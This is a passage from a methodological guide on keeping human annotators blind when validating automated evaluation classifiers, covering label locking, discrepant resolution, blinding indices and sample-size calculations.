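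The researchers then remove everything that could reveal a verdict. This includes scores and rationales, but also less obvious clues such as highlighted phrases, file names like "flagged_017" and item numbers that follow the order of the strata. Random identifiers can replace the file names and item numbers, provided that annotators cannot open the file that links the identifiers to the verdicts.

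Annotators also need the same text as the tool. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* tested a classifier that searches a model's output for attempts to run a testing program. The first annotator's copies stopped after 2,400 characters, so they left out a passage that the classifier had matched at character 2,585 of one output. A second annotator received longer copies. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.736 overall and 0.967 on the 62 outputs where both had read the same text, though those outputs were also shorter and perhaps easier.

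Showing annotators only the text the tool reads can hide errors they share with it. The stored outputs in that study ended at 4,000 characters, so neither the classifier nor the annotators could detect an attempt that came later, and their labels would still have agreed. If the tool reads only part of an output, some annotators should see the rest.

Each annotator should receive the outputs in a different random order. Shuffling hides which stratum each output came from and spreads any drift in the annotator's criteria evenly across the strata. If an annotator worked through the flagged outputs first and became more lenient halfway, the change would look like a difference between flagged and unflagged outputs.

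### Locking labels and settling disputes

Annotators who label without seeing the tool's answer have a harder task. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* accepts that grading first removes anchoring, but objects that people are poor at reducing a long response and a complex rubric to a single score. It proposes that experts specify which information matters and a language model find that information in each response. In a validation study, this help could introduce the model's errors into the reference labels. Asking annotators about one criterion at a time is a safer way to help them. Three EvalGen participants wanted this because they struggled to keep all the criteria in mind.

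Annotators should be free to correct earlier labels until they submit. Someone who is not labelling then stores a dated copy of the labels, and later changes do not count towards the main result. Annotators should not see any of the tool's verdicts until that copy is stored.

When annotators disagree with each other, another blind annotator can label the output from the rubric alone, without seeing the earlier labels or the tool's verdict. Researchers should decide in advance how to choose these outputs, and disagreement with the tool should not be a reason to choose one. They can also include some outputs on which the first annotators agreed, so that the new annotator can't assume every case is contentious. This also helps the researchers find out how often two people agree on a mistake.

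*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* shows what happens without such a rule. Its first annotator labelled 98 outputs blind and disagreed with the classifier on 13. The researchers returned those 13 with only the passage that the classifier had matched, which revealed part of the classifier's reason. The annotator changed 10 labels to agree with the classifier, and kappa rose from 0.713 to 0.936. The researchers do not treat the second figure as an estimate of reliability, because the annotator reconsidered only the disagreements, so agreement could only rise.

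Even random answers would have raised agreement. In the earlier example, a naive annotator matched the tool on 163 of 200 outputs, or 81.5%. If that annotator reconsidered the other 37 by tossing a coin, about half of those answers would switch to the tool's verdict, and agreement would rise to about 91%.

Some of the reversals in the classifier study were probably right. In most of the disputed outputs, the annotator had mistaken a block of code for the model's answer and stopped reading before the attempt further down. The second annotator, who was blind to the verdicts and to the first set of labels, agreed with the classifier much more often. Following a rule they had set beforehand, the researchers then sent all 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree to a third person, who disagreed with the classifier on 6 of them. Precision in the table is the share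 of the classifier's 40 clearest positive verdicts that the labels confirmed.

| Reference labels | Kappa with the classifier | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.713 | 70.0% |
| First annotator, after reconsidering the 13 disagreements | 0.936 | 95.0% |
| Second annotator | 0.936 | 97.5% |
| Final labels, after the third person's decisions | 0.871 | 90.0% |

The final labels are the best of the four, but the classifier still had some influence on them. An output could go to the third person because the classifier's label differed, even when both annotators agreed, and nobody rechecked the 83 outputs on which all three labels matched.

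Medical researchers call the one-sided version discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference, then use a third test only on patients for whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an appendix with an example of the method's problems.

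Researchers can still learn from the disagreements between the tool and the annotators if they keep the original result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of retesting samples on which a new test for joint infections and the comparison method had differed, but does not use them to recalculate the test's performance. A validation study can likewise report the tool's agreement with the blinded annotators first and then explain the tool's apparent errors.

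### Checking that the blinding held

Annotators may learn how a tool works from a colleague, a leaked file or the outputs themselves. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most medical trials never measure whether their blinding succeeded. Those that do usually ask people to guess what the researchers concealed. Annotators should answer such questions only after their labels are locked, because they can infer from the questions that something was concealed.

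Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways to score the guesses. The Bang index is calculated separately for each group:

(right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

A score of 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common, and 1 means everyone guessed right. The Simple index leaves out the "don't know" answers and compares how often the two groups made the same guess. A third measure, the James index, depends heavily on how many people answer "don't know".

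In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed first readings of heart scans and guessed whether software or a person had made each one, but did not have to guess how the software worked. For the 1,740 readings by the software, they were right 557 times, wrong 427 times and otherwise unsure, so the Bang index was 130/1,740, or 0.07, well within the usual cutoff of 0.2. But when they did guess, they said "AI" for 57% of the software's readings and 42% of the human ones. The Simple index was therefore 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.19, so the cardiologists evidently had some idea which readings were the software's. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call the cutoffs ad hoc and advise researchers to report the index values with their intervals.

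Looking at only one group's guesses can be misleading about whether blinding worked. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture correctly guessed that it was real, giving that group a Bang index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also believed it was real, so the patients could barely tell the two apart.

Asking annotators to guess the tool's verdicts needs a further adjustment, because even a naive annotator can beat a coin toss. One who matches the tool on 81.5% of outputs can guess 81.5% of the verdicts by repeating their own labels. The useful test is whether annotators can tell where the tool disagreed with them. Suppose an annotator labelled 100 replies "not a refusal" and the detector flagged 20 of them as refusals. If the annotator assumes that the detector always agrees with them, they will guess that it flagged none, and the Simple index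 for these replies is 0. If they guess "flagged" for 12 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80, the index is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

Even annotators who identify the tool's rule may have guessed it without a leak. Many people would suspect that a program might misclassify "I can't help with that, but here is how". To estimate how much is guesswork, researchers can put the same questions to a few outsiders who have read the outputs and the instructions but have had no contact with the team. They can also ask both groups to describe the rule and then pick it from a list of plausible ones. If the annotators do clearly better than the outsiders, information about the tool has probably reached them.

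An annotator who guesses the rule correctly could have used it, but may not have. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues say that the bias caused by such beliefs remains difficult to estimate. To measure the effect on labels, researchers need the randomised comparison of informed and naive annotators described earlier.

### How many outputs and annotators

The earlier example with clear and doubtful outputs gave 81.5% agreement for naive annotators and 89% for informed ones. Suppose each group labels its own set of outputs, with one label per output. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, each group needs

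(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.89 × 0.11 + 0.815 × 0.185) / (0.89 − 0.815)² ≈ 347

outputs, or about 350. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

The study needs fewer outputs if both groups label the same ones. It would need about 100 if knowledge of the rule were the only reason for an output's two labels to differ. It needs about 300 if the annotators also make independent judgements, as they do in the example.

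Concentrating on doubtful outputs reduces the required sample size much more. Agreement on those outputs was 50% for naive annotators and 75% for informed ones, so the same formula gives about 55 outputs per group. The researchers would have to choose the doubtful outputs without using the tool, for instance by taking those on which pilot annotators disagreed. The result would apply only to such outputs.

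These figures hold only if every label is independent, but labels from one person tend to resemble each other. By the formula given earlier for correlated judges, if an annotator's 50 labels have a correlation of just 0.02, they are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. Seven annotators with 50 labels each then provide the equivalent of 177 independent labels instead of 350. Giving each of them 100 outputs raises this only to 235, whereas recruiting seven more people to label 50 each doubles it to 354. With only one informed and one naive annotator, no number of outputs can separate the effect of knowing the rule from other differences between the two people.

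### When the only annotators are the authors

A small team can divide the work so that one author builds the tool and another labels without reading its prompt or code. If everyone has to help with both, the authors can label the test outputs before they design the tool, when it has no rules yet that could influence their labels. They might then fit the tool to the test outputs they have seen. This risk is smaller than the one it replaces only if the team develops the tool on other outputs and does not look at the test outputs again until the tool is finished.

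Authors who act as annotators can also hide a good deal from themselves. The two annotators in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study were authors who knew what the project was about. A web page showed them one passage at a time in shuffled order and hid which paper and which year's collection it came from. This method can't hide the date of a passage that mentions a recent model, but it takes almost no effort.

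Kahan and colleagues describe two further options from trials in which full blinding was impossible. In a trial on bleeding in the stomach and gut, every doctor in a hospital knew which treatment its patients received. The researchers made the definition of a bleed more objective by counting one only if an internal examination showed blood, so doctors did not have to judge how serious the symptoms were. In a trial on fluid around the lungs, the patient's own doctor could order another drainage if an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space. Otherwise, the doctor and a colleague who did not know the treatment had to agree on the decision.

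The second arrangement suits a team that can get only a few hours of outside help. Authors label the replies that meet a strict written test, such as containing no information that the user asked for, and an outsider labels the rest. An independent label is most useful for doubtful outputs, because the rule mainly affects those.

Making the definition more objective is riskier, because the most objective criterion may not measure the construct well. Kahan and colleagues point out that a fall in haemoglobin is easy to measure but can miss real bleeding. Similarly, counting stock phrases to identify refusals would be easy but could miss real refusals.

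If no outsider is available, the authors can still publish their result as agreement with informed annotators.

### What to report

- The rubric, the date on which the researchers froze it, and any later changes.
- How they chose the outputs, the size of each stratum, and the results before and after reweighting.
- Who the annotators were, how many labelled each output, and how often they agreed with each other before anyone settled disputes.
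- What the annotators knew about the tool's workings, its verdicts and reasons, the source of the outputs, the hypothesis and the selection.
- The full table of human labels against verdicts, with agreement and kappa, separately for clear and doubtful outputs.
- The rule for settling disputes, and how many labels it moved towards the tool and away from it.
- The annotators' guesses about the verdicts and the rule, as counts.
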